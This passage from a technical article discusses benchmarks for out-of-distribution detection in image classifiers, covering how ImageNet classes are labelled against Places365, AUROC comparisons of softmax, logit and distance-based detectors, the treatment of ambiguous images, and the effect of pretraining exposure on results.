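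Matching class names found 32 classes that the two collections share. Recalcati and colleagues judged the ImageNet classes by hand and assigned 356 of the 1,000 to the ID side. Their criterion was much broader than a shared name because it included objects typical of a scene, such as a bed in a bedroom. Name matching can also miss identical classes whose names differ in spelling or punctuation, as it did with "carrousel" and "shoe shop".

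They also tried an automatic method that measures how closely two concepts are connected in the tree of the WordNet dictionary. With three cut-offs, it moved 56, 90 or 140 ImageNet classes to the ID side. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. OODL is a detector that fits a boundary around the embeddings of ID images.

| OOD images | Max. softmax | Largest logit | OODL |
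|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet without the 32 shared classes | 64.4 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet, 56 similar classes counted as ID | 64.0 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| ImageNet, 90 similar classes counted as ID | 63.4 | 68.1 | 70.2 |
| ImageNet, 140 similar classes counted as ID | 62.3 | 66.3 | 69.5 |

OODL had the highest AUROC in all five tests, but the largest logit generally did better with the hand-made labels, reaching 75.9%. The labelling method can therefore change which detector looks best.

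Both labelling methods can introduce bias. The WordNet measures connect an alp with a mountain, because an alp is a kind of mountain, but they don't adequately capture the relation between an object and the scene that contains it. Hand labels can capture that relation, but may also hide a network's mistakes. The classifier assigned most dogs to "veterinarian office" or "kennel", apparently regardless of the background. If the annotators count dogs as ID because they belong in such scenes, a detector that accepts a dog on a beach is scored as correct even though the classifier's label is wrong. Recalcati and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results.

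### Images without a clear label

Some classes are not clearly ID or OOD. Recalcati and colleagues also graded the 397 classes of SUN397, another scene collection, from 0 (the same as a Places365 class) to 3 (unrelated). Grade 2 meant that a class usually contains features of an ID class. There were 78 OOD classes if grade 2 counted as OOD and 46 if it counted as ID, so the status of 32 classes depended on this decision.

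NINCO leaves out ambiguous images. Such images can't be used to check whether a detector's verdict is right. If annotators label them practically at random, even an excellent detector will appear to be wrong on them about half the time. One objection to leaving them out is that the test becomes too easy, since deployed systems will encounter ambiguous images.

Experimenters can still report how much the ambiguous images could change the false positive rate. Suppose a detector accepts 180 of 900 clearly OOD images and 60 of 100 ambiguous ones. Its false positive rate on the clear images is 20%. If the 60 accepted ambiguous images are ID and the 40 rejected ones are OOD, the rate is 180/940, or 19.1%. If the accepted ones are OOD and the rejected ones are ID, the rate is 240/960, or 25%. Any detector whose rate on the same images falls outside this range is reliably better or worse.

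Other difficult images should stay in the test because only their class is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several training classes, so they are certainly ID even though no single label is correct. Li and colleagues found that softmax-type scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A test with only single-object photographs would hide this weakness.

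### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues use results like this to argue more broadly that no adjustment to a softmax or distance score can make it measure whether an input comes from another distribution. A softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure of the label, and a distance score measures whether the embedding is unusual.

Their simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. When dogs were the OOD class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their embeddings overlapped. Although the ID and OOD images had no class in common, the detector computed its distances from embeddings that did not separate them.

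Li and colleagues tested whether this also happens in larger networks. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings that four ImageNet-trained networks produced for both ID and OOD images. They considered any error this "oracle" made in separating new ID and OOD images irreducible. On difficult OOD data, that error was considerable.

"Irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier is not the best possible detector. Suppose ID embeddings lie close to 0 on a line, while half the OOD embeddings lie close to −5 and half close to 5. A linear classifier has an AUROC of about 0.5, but the distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly. The oracle's error may therefore overestimate the overlap.

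A second experiment tested whether the Mahalanobis distance makes good use of the information in the embeddings. Li and colleagues reduced the embeddings to between 32 and 256 directions, chosen using the OOD data. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. But with one of the transformers, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. A developer who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will look like cannot reliably choose which directions to keep.

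Modelling the ID data more accurately does not solve the problem either. In one example, ID inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD inputs with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking inputs by the exact ID density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong model, centred far to the left of 0, ranks smaller numbers as more familiar and reaches 0.921. But if the OOD mean were −2, the exact density would still reach 0.855, while the wrong model would fall to 0.079. The exact density is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which side of 0 the OOD inputs lie on.

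Some of the evidence against softmax scores is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues report that all the methods they tried performed close to chance on the "striped" class of Textures. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found many zebras in that class, and a good detector should accept those as in-distribution.

The critique is a convincing argument against a universal detector, and Fang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their theory. It is less convincing against using these scores at all, because the best detector on the cleaned test images was far from perfect but much better than chance. Li and colleagues also found that adding a distance score to a softmax score brought no clear benefit on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, although combining the two kinds of signal did help in NNGuide's own tests.

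The most direct alternative is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else", but this has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The examples of the extra class have to resemble the OOD inputs the system will encounter, which developers often cannot predict.

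### Classes the network saw in pretraining

Many current networks are trained on far more data than the ID training set. The images in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on that collection may have been trained on the test images and their labels. It is hard to establish which classes are new to a network like DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images.

The test can still be valid if the network's pretraining data included the OOD classes. The ID classes define what the detector should accept, so an image of any other class is still OOD. But a good result then shows only that the detector can exclude classes that were in the pretraining data, not how it would respond to an object that was absent from all of the training data.

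Pretraining generally improves detection, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from exposure to the test classes. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance had less than half the FPR with a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K as with one trained only on ImageNet-1K. But ImageNet-21K also adds many other images and classes, which may produce better embeddings in general. To isolate the effect of exposure, an experimenter would have to remove the test classes from the pretraining data, retrain the network and compare the results. Mondal and colleagues' tuning method also retrains networks without certain classes, but doing so with DINOv2's training data would take far more compute.

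Exposure does not guarantee good detection either. Li and colleagues tested twelve networks of increasing size, up to the largest version of DINOv2. Even with that model, a linear classifier given both ID and OOD embeddings had an error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best ordinary detector did worse. Error rates were also high on Fi-ImageNet-1k, even with DINOv3.
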